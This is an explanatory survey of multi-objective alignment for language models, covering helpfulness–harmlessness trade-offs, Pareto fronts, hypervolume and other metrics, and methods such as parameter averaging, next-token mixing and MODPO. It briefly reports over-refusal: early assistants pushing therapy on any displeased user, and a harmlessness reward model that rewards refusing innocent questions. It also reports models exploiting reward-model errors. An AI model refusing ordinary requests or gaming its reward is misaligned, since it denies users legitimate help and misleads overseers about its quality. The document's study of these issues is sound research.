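# Trade-off fronts from mixing aligned language models at inference, compared with retrained and conditioned models

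## Why one language model may need many trade-offs, and how they can be supplied

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to imitate a large body of text, then give it alignment training, which makes it more likely to produce responses that people prefer. In the most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses to prompts, each response receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward. Multi-objective alignment uses several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and aims to let users choose how much each counts instead of fixing the balance in advance, as ordinary RLHF does.

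### Reward models and the penalty for straying

The reward comes from a second network, the reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out what has become the usual recipe. They showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then took a language model, attached an output that returns a single number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss for one comparison between a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ is

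$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one response scores a point higher than another, people are therefore predicted to prefer it about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and the zero point is arbitrary.

A reward model approximates human judgment imperfectly, and a language model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic showed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained language models against one of the two, and scored the results with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

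The standard remedy is a penalty for straying from the reference model, that is, the model as it stood before alignment training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used one, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the exploitation of reward-model errors as the reason for it. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more probable the trained model's own responses have become, on average and on a logarithmic scale, than they were under the reference model:

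$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. Training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity, where $\beta$ sets the price of straying. Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two jobs: it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it holds the model near the sort of text that the reward model saw in its own training. Practice varies a good deal on the price. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it, while Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use 0.2. (The two numbers are only loosely comparable, since their reward models differ.)

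### Why the objectives conflict

An objective is a quality to maximise, which in practice means whatever its reward model scores highly. Researchers study helpfulness and harmlessness more than any other pair. Bai and colleagues collected separate human comparisons for each, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting judgments of the other. Their language models showed the same tension. Early in the project, many recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because a flat refusal is enough to score well on a harmful request, and refusing is much easier to learn than being useful.

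Some of this conflict may come from how they gathered the data. In the conversations about harm, the crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data contain many examples of what to avoid but few good answers to bad requests. Better data would not remove the conflict entirely, though. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had annotators rank the same answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, because the two judgments can differ. For example, an accurate, thorough answer to a dangerous question is helpful but also harmful.

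Humour, the usual third objective, conflicts with helpfulness because the humour reward model favours short, casual replies, while the helpfulness reward model favours long, detailed ones.

Lee and colleagues measured these conflicts by counting how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The responses came from a model that had not been optimised for any of the objectives. Rankings from unrelated reward models would match half the time. Rankings for harmlessness and helpfulness matched on only 26% of pairs, and those for humour and helpfulness on 36% to 38%, depending on the prompts. For summaries, rankings for general quality and for faithfulness to the original post matched on 44% of pairs, which is close to chance, so the trade-off between them is much smaller.

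A single reward model trained on both kinds of judgment, even a perfect one, would impose one balance on everybody. Joint models can also miss many judgments that specialised models get right. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained fifty-four small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Of the test items that at least one specialised model got right, the joint models got right only 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a demanding standard, because whenever two specialised models disagree about a pair of responses, one of them must be right. The models were also small, and Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handle the mixture better.

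Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that combining several aims into one number leaves the engineer to make a decision that should belong to the users. The engineer has to guess both what the eventual users want and how the system will respond to the chosen rewards. The second guess is harder than it looks because doubling the reward for one aim need not double the result. Users' priorities may also be unknown at training time, and when they change, a system with one fixed balance has to be retrained. These arguments come from cases like reservoirs and wind farms, but they also apply to language models. A homework helper for children and a reference tool for toxicologists, for example, would need different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness.

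### Weightings and the Pareto front

A weighting is a list of non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to 1. The weighting (0.8, 0.2) gives harmlessness four times the share of helpfulness. The simplest way to use a weighting $w$ is a weighted sum, also known as linear scalarization: multiply each reward by its share and add. Alignment training with $M$ objectives then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, r_m(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

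a problem whose exact solution underlies several of the methods to come. The shares mean what they seem to mean only if the rewards have similar scales. A reward whose scores range twice as widely counts for more than its nominal share, which is why many researchers standardise the scores first.

Now suppose that four models have the following average scores (the numbers are invented).

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Weighted sum at (0.9, 0.1) | at (0.5, 0.5) | at (0.1, 0.9) |
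|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.82 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| D | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 1.74 |

Model B scores higher than C on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose C if only these two scores matter. In general, one model Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. None of A, B and D dominates another, because switching between any two of them raises one score and lowers the other. Their scores form the Pareto front of this set, which consists of the score combinations where no objective can be improved without worsening another.

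As the weighting shifts, the weighted sum is highest for A, then B, then D, but never for C. When every share is positive, a dominated model cannot win, because the model that dominates it has a higher weighted sum. When one share is zero, a dominated model can tie for the highest sum, because the model that dominates it may be better only on the objective that carries no weight. Some fronts also contain points that no weighted sum selects.

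For real language models, the candidates are all the models that training could produce. Nobody can list them all, so researchers can only approximate the true Pareto front from below.

### Four ways to supply the trade-offs

The direct way to supply many trade-offs is per-weighting training, which runs a separate alignment training on the weighted sum of the objectives for every weighting that someone may want. Each model is trained for exactly the trade-off it will serve, but the compute required grows with the number of weightings. In steps of 0.1, there are eleven weightings of two objectives and sixty-six of three. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, had the resources to run this method for only five weightings as a comparison.

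Parameter averaging trains a separate model, called an expert, for each objective and then combines the experts. For the weighting (0.7, 0.3), it sets every parameter of a new model to 70% of the first expert's value plus 30% of the second's. The new model takes no more compute to run than either expert. The experts must share an architecture and a starting point, and it is far from obvious that averaging their parameters should produce a model that balances the objectives accordingly.

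Next-token mixing also starts from experts but leaves their parameters unchanged. At every step, each expert assigns a probability to every possible next token. For each token, the method raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's share and multiplies the results. It then chooses the next token from these products. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that the experts may differ in size, provided they cut text into the same tokens. However, all the experts have to run throughout the response.

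The remaining route is to train a single model that takes the desired trade-off as part of its input. In reward-conditioned training, the input includes target scores, and the model learns from examples to write responses that match them. In preference-conditioned training, the input includes the weighting itself, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and training rewards the model according to that weighting. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent research has shifted from separate models towards conditioned ones, mainly because of cost.

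For $N$ weightings and $M$ objectives, the routes need the following numbers of models.

| Route | Models trained | Models stored | Models run per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-weighting training | $N$ | $N$ | 1 |
| Parameter averaging | $M$ | $M$ | 1 |
| Next-token mixing | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ |
| One conditioned model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each "model" counted in this table may be a full copy or just an adapter, a small set of extra parameters on top of a shared base model. Researchers often train only adapters, which need much less storage than the same number of full copies.

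Averaging and mixing both use experts trained at a few fixed weightings, typically the extremes, and a formula supplies everything in between. Lee and colleagues instead train a conditioned model on the intermediate trade-offs, so that these are, in their words, "optimized rather than assembled". How much of the front, if any, is lost when the intermediate trade-offs are assembled at inference (when the model is in use) without training for them? The natural comparison is with models trained separately for each weighting, but it is imperfect because reinforcement learning is unstable, and a model trained for a given weighting may still fall short of the best model for it.

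### The usual test bed

Most of the experiments on this question share their materials. The most common source of prompts is HH-RLHF, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues gathered. The version that Yang and colleagues use has about 160,000 prompts. The dataset remains popular, and Tanwar and Atanasova counted over 28,000 monthly downloads as of October 2026.

BeaverTails consists of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, with responses from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its larger release has 333,963 annotated question–answer pairs. The crowdworkers who ranked the responses agreed on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the human judgments are rather noisy. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sibling dataset that also keeps helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separate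 and covers 44,600 prompts.

For summarization, researchers use Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of Reddit posts, known as TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). The filtered set has 123,169 posts and comes with 64,832 human comparisons of summaries.

The language models typically have about 7 billion parameters, and the most common is Llama-2-7B, from 2023. The reward models are public and smaller. Those for harmlessness and helpfulness are versions of GPT-2 trained on the two halves of HH-RLHF, and the humour reward comes from a classifier that labels text as humorous or not.

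These reward models have quirks that affect every method alike. Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness model rewards refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a second harmlessness model not used in training penalised the same refusals. A high harmlessness score on HH-RLHF can therefore reflect needless refusal. The problem does not arise on BeaverTails, where the questions are harmful and refusing is usually right.

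To test a method on two objectives, researchers usually use eleven weightings, from (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.9) up to (1, 0). At each weighting, they generate responses to prompts held back from training (Yang and colleagues used two thousand) and average the scores for each objective. The eleven resulting points are the method's measured front. It may lie well inside the true Pareto front, and some of its points may even dominate others. To compare two measured fronts, researchers most often use the hypervolume, the area of score space that a front dominates.

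## How the quality of a front is measured

Measured fronts often cross, with one method ahead in the middle and the other at the ends, so a plot alone may not show which is better. Researchers therefore reduce each front to a few numbers. These numbers all depend on how they are computed, and some choices in the computation can reverse a ranking.

### Hypervolume

A model that scores 3 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness dominates every score combination that is lower on both. That region has no lower end, so hypervolume counts only the part above a chosen bad combination of scores, the reference point. For several models, it is the area that at least one of them dominates, with overlaps counted once. Zitzler and Thiele introduced the measure to assess algorithms, and according to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*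 (2013), later researchers also used it to guide the search for solutions. For a set of points $P$ and a reference point $r$, *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) writes it as

$$\mathrm{HV}(P; r) = \Lambda\big(\{q \in \mathbb{R}^M : \text{some } p \in P \text{ has } p > q > r\}\big),$$

where the inequalities must hold on every objective and $\Lambda$ means area for two objectives and volume for three.

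Suppose that users can ask for three weightings, (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and that two methods respond with these average scores (again invented):

- Method A: (4, 1), (3, 3), (1, 4)
- Method B: (5, 0.5), (2.5, 2.5), (0.5, 5)

With the reference point at (0, 0), method A's region splits into three vertical strips. Between 0 and 1 on the first axis, the tallest point is (1, 4), so the strip has an area of 1 × 4. Between 1 and 3, the tallest remaining point is (3, 3), which gives 2 × 3. Beyond 3 only (4, 1) is left, and it adds 1 × 1. The same procedure works for method B:

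$$\mathrm{HV}_A = 4 + 6 + 1 = 11, \qquad \mathrm{HV}_B = 2.5 + 5 + 1.25 = 8.75.$$

Hypervolume has some attractive properties. Dominated points add nothing to it. Doubling the scale of one reward (and moving the reference point to match) doubles every method's hypervolume, so the ranking doesn't change. If one method's front lies entirely inside the region that another dominates, the inner front can't rank higher under any choice of reference point. Comparing fronts by hypervolume becomes harder when they cross, as A and B do.

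### The reference-point problem

Now move the reference point to (−3, −3). The strips become wider and taller, and the totals are

$$\mathrm{HV}_A = 28 + 12 + 4 = 44, \qquad \mathrm{HV}_B = 28 + 11 + 8.75 = 47.75.$$

Method B now has the larger hypervolume, although only the reference point has changed. Moving that point back by a distance $d$ on both axes adds a strip of width $d$ along each axis and a square in the corner. Each strip's length is the method's best score on that objective, so the hypervolume grows by $d$ times the sum of the two best scores, plus $d^2$. The best scores sum to 8 for A and 10 for B, so the two hypervolumes are equal at $d = 1.125$, and B's is larger beyond that. Moving the reference point further away makes the comparison depend more on the best score at each end of the front and less on the compromises in between.

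A reference point very close to the front has the opposite effect. *R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* (2018) considers a reference point at the front's nadir, which combines the front's worst score on each objective. The end points then contribute nothing to the hypervolume, and their contributions grow as the reference point moves away. With the reference point at (1, 1), for example, both of B's end points fall outside the counted region and B's hypervolume drops to 2.25.

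Hypervolume can hide large gaps in a front when the reference point is far away. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a small game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The game has ten optimal trade-offs. One method found only the two extremes, but its hypervolume was 777.66, against 801.84 for the complete front. The reference point had a time score of −50, while no optimal route scores below about −8.6, so the route to the richest treasure alone accounts for about 770 of the total. With a time reference of −10, the same two routes would have about 58% of the full front's hypervolume instead of 97%.

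Researchers who compare aligned language models often derive the reference point from their own results. Lee and colleagues take the lowest average score on each objective over all methods and weightings, then subtract a tenth of the range. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, use the worst values across all their experiments. This practice is also common in other kinds of optimisation. *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the worst point from all runs and methods, with a 1% margin, when a benchmark has no published reference point. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) follows the same rule as Lee and colleagues because it makes the reference point worse than every point on every front, so no useful point is excluded, without placing it needlessly far away.

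The drawback is that adding a method can change every score and even reverse the ranking. The rule of Lee and colleagues puts the reference point at (0.05, 0.05) when only A and B are compared, and A leads by 10.60 to 8.25. Adding a third, useless method with a single point at (−2.5, −2.5) moves the reference point to (−3.25, −3.25), and B then leads by 51.81 to 47.56.

Researchers can choose a reference point that doesn't depend on the methods being compared. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) and *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) both set it from solutions drawn at random. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning* uses zero for accuracies, since no accuracy can be lower. Reward scores have no such natural minimum, but researchers can still fix a reference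 point in advance. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, convert each helpfulness and harmlessness score $s$ to $(s+9)/18$ and use (0, 0), which is a raw score of −9 on both. Because this point is fixed, another group could add a method to the comparison without changing the existing results.

Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the reference point, the reward models and the prompts all match. Percentage differences have the same problem. Method A's hypervolume is 26% higher than B's in the first calculation and 8% lower in the second. Tan and colleagues report a hypervolume about 32% above that of Rewards-in-Context on BeaverTails, but this figure holds only for their reference point.

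Hypervolume also depends on how many weightings are tested. On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with the reference point at (0, 0), five evenly spaced points have a hypervolume of 0.375 and eleven have 0.45, which is 20% more. Comparisons with per-weighting training are prone to this bias because each point requires training another model, which limits the number of points. Karouzos and Aletras, for example, test their separately trained models at five weightings and most other methods at eleven. Tan and colleagues test six weightings and leave out the two extremes, where the reference point has the most influence.

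### Measures that take the weighting into account

Hypervolume treats a front as a set of points and ignores which weighting produced each one. Two more invented methods show the consequences. The first, "A reversed", has the same three points as A but gives them to the wrong users. Anyone who asks for pure harmlessness gets (1, 4), and anyone who asks for pure helpfulness gets (4, 1). The second is a fixed model that scores (3.5, 3.5) whatever the weighting.

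| Measure | A | B | A reversed | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 11 | 8.75 | 11 | 12.25 |
| Hypervolume from (−3, −3) | 44 | 47.75 | 44 | 42.25 |
| Mean inner product | 3.67 | 4.17 | 1.67 | 3.50 |
| Worst-served weighting | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Gap between best- and worst-served | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Span, each objective | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Reversals, each objective | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
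| Non-dominated points | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Sparsity | 5 | 10.25 | 5 | – |
| Inverted generational distance | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 2.36 |

Lee and colleagues use three measures based on the weighted sum of scores that a user receives. If $J(w)$ lists the average scores a method achieves when asked for weighting $w$, that sum is $s(w) = \sum_m w_m J_m(w)$. The mean inner product is the average of $s(w)$ over the tested weightings. The score of the worst-served weighting is the smallest $s(w)$, and the gap is the largest $s(w)$ minus the smallest.

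The mean inner product reveals the problem with A reversed and, unlike hypervolume from (0, 0), ranks A above the fixed model. It also ranks B above A, so it can disagree with hypervolume about legitimate methods too. It depends on the relative scales of the rewards, and because it averages over users, good results at most weightings can hide a bad failure at one.

The score at the worst-served weighting reveals that kind of failure, but it is sensitive to the arbitrary zero point of the reward models. Suppose 5 is added to every harmlessness score, which does not change the responses. All the mean inner products rise by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. But the worst-served score rises from 3 to 4 for A and from 2.5 to 5 for B, so B overtakes A.

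A model can achieve a small gap by ignoring the weighting, as Lee and colleagues warn, or by serving its best-served users less well, so a small gap does not establish fairness. In their BeaverTails experiment with harmlessness and helpfulness, plain parameter averaging had a gap of 2.03 and Panacea, a single conditioned model, had a gap of 1.25. Their worst-served scores were nearly the same, at 0.29 and 0.32. Panacea's gap was smaller because its best-served weighting scored only about 1.56, compared with 2.33 for parameter averaging.

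Hayes and colleagues favour measures based on what users would gain, mainly because a given increase in hypervolume has no practical meaning. In their reservoir example, one training step almost doubled the expected benefit to users but raised the hypervolume by only 30%. Their expected utility metric lets every imagined user pick the best point from the whole front, then averages the results:

$$\mathrm{EUM} = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{p \in P} u(p)\Big],$$

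where $u$ describes how much a user values a combination of scores. If every user values a weighted sum, and the same weightings are used for both measures, the expected utility is never below the mean inner product. The difference is what users lose when the model gives them the wrong point from its own front. For A it is zero, and for A reversed it is 2. They also describe the maximum utility loss, which is the most that any user could lose by choosing from the measured front instead of the true one. In practice, the combined results of all the compared methods usually stand in for the true front.

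### Measures of range, order and spacing

Karouzos and Aletras report three quantities that show whether the weighting has any effect. The span is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest average score across the tested weightings. A reversal occurs when an objective's share rises from one tested weighting to the next but its average score falls. The number of non-dominated points is the number of settings worth offering.

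A wide span is only useful if the front is good. On maths problems with formatting instructions, using Qwen3.6-27B, a method that routes between experts had an accuracy span of 0.77, while Karouzos and Aletras's method, LambdaMix, had 0.48. But the router's extra range was all at lower accuracy, and LambdaMix had the higher hypervolume, at 0.89 against 0.82. The problem is even clearer with task arithmetic, a form of parameter averaging in which the experts' shares vary independently. Karouzos and Aletras tried 25 combinations on helpfulness and harmlessness with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The scores varied by 0.89 on helpfulness and 0.74 on harmlessness, but one combination dominated all the others, so the method offered no trade-off between the two.

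Hayes and colleagues describe sparsity, a measure of the gaps along a front. It is calculated by sorting the scores on each objective, adding up the squared distances between neighbours across all objectives, and dividing by the number of points minus one. Neighbouring scores in A are 1 and 2 apart on both objectives, which gives (1 + 4 + 1 + 4)/2 = 5. Lower is better. In the submarine game, sparsity showed the problem that hypervolume missed, at 344 for the two extreme routes and under 9 for the full front. However, a front with all its points crowded into one corner also has low sparsity, so the front's span should be reported too.

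Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point of a reference front to the method's nearest point. It also reflected the missing routes in the submarine game, where the true front is available. The method with two of the ten routes had a distance of 4.12, while one that found nine had 0.14. For language models, Tan and colleagues use the pooled non-dominated points of all their methods as a substitute for the true front, and the table does the same with the invented methods. As with a reference point derived from the results, every distance then depends on which other methods are in the comparison. If the pool contained only A and B, A's distance would be 0.45 instead of 0.59.

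The additive ε-indicator also compares a method with a reference front, but it measures the worst shortfall. It is the smallest amount that, added to all the method's scores, would let the method match every point of the reference front. Against the pool of A and B, it is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so it ranks B above A, the reverse of the ranking by inverted generational distance. Hayes and colleagues prefer it to hypervolume because it gives an upper limit on how much a user can lose.

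Tan and colleagues also measure compliance, the cosine of the angle between the weighting and the list of scores. A compliance of 1 means that the scores are in exactly the requested proportions. The measure is questionable for rewards whose zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all of Method A's scores lowers its compliance from 0.98 to 0.86, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

### High hypervolume from models that ignore the weighting

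Karouzos and Aletras tested real examples of the fixed model in the table. They used several methods to train four base models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two of the methods, DynamicRW and ParetoPO, each produce one fixed model that takes no weighting as input, so its span is zero. On all four base models, both methods had a higher hypervolume than three of the four conditioned baselines. With Qwen3.5-9B, the fixed models scored 0.732 and 0.724, and those three baselines scored between 0.691 and 0.710.

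The weighting hardly affected the three conditioned models either. None of their average scores varied by more than 0.19 across eleven weightings. Over the ten steps from one weighting to the next, each objective's score moved in the wrong direction four to seven times, about as often as it would by chance.

Karouzos and Aletras also trained a version of LambdaMix for the even weighting alone, then tested it at all eleven settings. Its hypervolume was 0.820, compared with 0.776 for the best competing method on the same base model and 0.874 for the full method. It therefore reached 94% of the full method's hypervolume while offering almost no control. Changing the setting moved its average helpfulness by only 0.12 and its average harmlessness by 0.17, whereas both moved by more than 1.9 with the full method.

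The reference point explains much of this. At the even weighting, the full method scores 5.6 for helpfulness and 8.5 for harmlessness, about 15 and 17 points above the reference point. A span of two points is small compared with those distances, so the hypervolume mostly reflects how good the model is overall. With a closer reference point, the hypervolume would depend more on the range of trade-offs.

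### What none of these measures can detect

All of these measures are calculated from average reward scores, so they miss anything those averages leave out. The most obvious omission is distance from the reference model, which training penalises but the fronts do not show. A method with a weaker penalty can score higher by moving further from that model, and may then appear to beat a model trained separately for the same weighting. The measures also do not capture fluency directly. Repetitive or stilted text lowers a method's result only if the reward models give it lower scores.

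Exploitation of the reward models is a more serious problem because it inflates every measure. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether training has reached the intended front or merely overfitted to the reward models. They also had a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rate responses from 0 to 10, and its ratings did not always agree with the reward models' scores. Averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge gave 7.13 to a model trained for a single objective and 6.49 to Rewards-in-Context, while the reward models gave them 0.44 and 0.66. Judges have biases too, but a ranking that depends on the scorer is weak evidence about the methods. Another useful check is to score the responses with reward models that were not used in training.

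Noise also affects how methods rank. Lee and colleagues repeat their measurements over five seeds (different random starting conditions). On summarization, their method MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume, 1.478, followed by Bone Soups, a form of parameter averaging, at 1.470. The gap of 0.008 is much smaller than MAESTRO's standard deviation of 0.111, so the two are effectively tied. Karouzos and Aletras give a single value for each method and don't indicate how much a second training run would change it. Tan and colleagues report standard deviations for their average scores, but these describe variation between test prompts, not between training runs.

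Noise can also inflate both hypervolume and span. Hypervolume is calculated from only the non-dominated points, and when the estimates are noisy, these will include points that scored well by chance. The span has the same bias because it takes the highest and lowest of several noisy averages. The effect is largest on small test sets. In one of Karouzos and Aletras's tasks, models rewrote 111 test comments to hide personal details, so a single changed verdict moves the average by 0.009. Several of the baselines had a span of 0.018 on this score, equivalent to two changed verdicts. Hayes and colleagues recommend a separate, thorough evaluation of the candidate models before choosing between them.

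Finally, averages hide what happens on individual prompts. Karouzos and Aletras show LambdaMix's responses to one question about manipulative marketing. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the helpfulness score rises from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, but the harmlessness score falls from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rises to 7.8. The response for the even weighting is therefore worse on both objectives than the response for pure helpfulness. Over the whole test set, however, the same model's average harmlessness never rose as the weight on helpfulness increased.

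A model can have a good average without giving any balanced responses. For example, a model that refuses half of all prompts and answers the rest without caution could land in the middle of the front. Hayes and colleagues make a similar distinction for commuters, who may want to balance cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one. For someone who asks a chatbot a single question, the balance within that response matters more than the average.

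### What a sound comparison would report

A table of average scores for every method, weighting and seed is the most useful thing to publish. Anyone can then compute hypervolume from any reference point, and later papers that use the same reward models and prompts can add their own methods. The reported hypervolume should use a reference point fixed before the experiment, and preferably be repeated with a second one, nearer or further away, to show whether the ranking depends on that choice. All methods should be tested at the same weightings, including the extremes. If it is practical to train a separate model for only five weightings, hypervolume for the other methods should also be computed on just those five.

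Alongside hypervolume, the mean inner product and the score at the worst-served weighting show how well a method serves users, while spans and reversals show whether users have any control. A fixed model trained for the even weighting is a useful baseline that takes little compute, since a steerable model that cannot beat it has little to offer. Each point should be reported with its KL divergence from the reference model, a score from a reward model or judge not used in training, and the share of prompts on which changing the weighting moves the scores in the requested direction. Several training runs per method let readers distinguish real differences from chance variation.

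## Training a separate model for each weighting

Training a separate model for each weighting is the usual standard for judging methods that offer trade-offs with less compute. Developers can train each model by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards, known as multi-objective RLHF, or directly on human comparisons. In theory both methods produce the same model, but in practice both fall short of it by an amount that nobody can measure directly.

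### Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum

Multi-objective RLHF needs one reward model per objective. The developer picks a weighting and runs ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum of the rewards. The most common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. It trains an extra network to predict the expected score, and it limits how far one update can move the model.

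For the next weighting, the developer goes back to the reference model and starts again. The runs share the reward models but nothing else.

### The best possible model for a weighting

The penalised weighted sum has an exact solution. Write $R_w(x,y) = \sum_m w_m r_m(x,y)$ for the weighted reward of a response, and define

$$\pi^*_w(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_w(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z_w(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_w(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

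where $Z_w(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*_w(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z_w(x).$$

Substituting this into the training objective for a prompt $x$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[R_w(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = \beta \log Z_w(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_w\big).$$

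The first term on the right does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*_w$. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the weighted reward divided by $\beta$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model can give only three responses to a risky question, with invented (harmlessness, helpfulness) scores of (2, −1) for a refusal, (1, 1) for a cautious answer and (−1, 2) for a full answer.

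| Response | Reference model | Even weighting, β = 0.5 | Weighting (0.9, 0.1), β = 0.5 | Even weighting, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20% | 13% | 72% | 0.4% |
| Cautious answer | 30% | 54% | 27% | 98.5% |
| Full answer | 50% | 33% | 1% | 1.1% |

The weighting decides which response gains, and $\beta$ decides by how much. Real models have far too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z_w(x)$, so developers have to approximate the solution by training. (The same formula is the starting point for next-token mixing.)

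The formula also explains why researchers use per-weighting training as the benchmark. No model can have a higher penalised weighted sum than $\pi^*_w$ at weighting $w$. If an averaged or mixed model beats a per-weighting run on that measure, the run did not reach its optimum. A higher reward alone does not show this, because the model's penalty may also be larger.

### MODPO: training on comparisons instead

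Reinforcement learning is slow, partly because the model has to keep writing new responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, avoids this by using the rearranged formula with a single reward. Any language model implies a score for each response. The score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. DPO trains the language model so that these scores predict people's choices between two responses, as a reward model's scores would. The unknown $Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when their scores are compared.

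Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended this to several objectives and called the result MODPO. It needs human comparisons for one objective, $k$, and reward models for the others. Solving the rearranged formula for $r_k$ and putting the result into the usual loss for comparisons gives

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right] - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{m \neq k} w_m\big[r_m(x,y^+) - r_m(x,y^-)\big]\right).$$

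The last term, the margin, accounts for the other objectives' contribution to the weighted reward, so that the model does not learn from objective $k$ alone. Suppose people prefer one answer to another for helpfulness, by the equivalent of one point, but it scores three points lower for harmlessness. With equal weights, its weighted reward relative to the other answer is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. At $\beta$ = 0.5, ordinary DPO on helpfulness would take the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's under the reference model and multiply it by about 7.4. MODPO should divide that ratio by about 7.4, even though the answer is the preferred one in the training data.

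If objective $k$ has all the weight, the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO. If it has no weight, computing the loss would mean dividing by zero, so Zhou and colleagues use a model trained only on the other objective.

A simpler alternative, DPO loss weighting, computes an ordinary DPO loss for each objective and adds the losses in proportion to the weighting. This produces a different model than weighting the rewards does. In the example, people would choose the first answer 73% of the time when judging helpfulness and 5% when judging harmlessness. Loss weighting averages these percentages to get 39%, while the weighted reward of −1 corresponds to 27%. Averaging percentages understates strong preferences, because a preference of 99% counts for hardly more than one of 95%.

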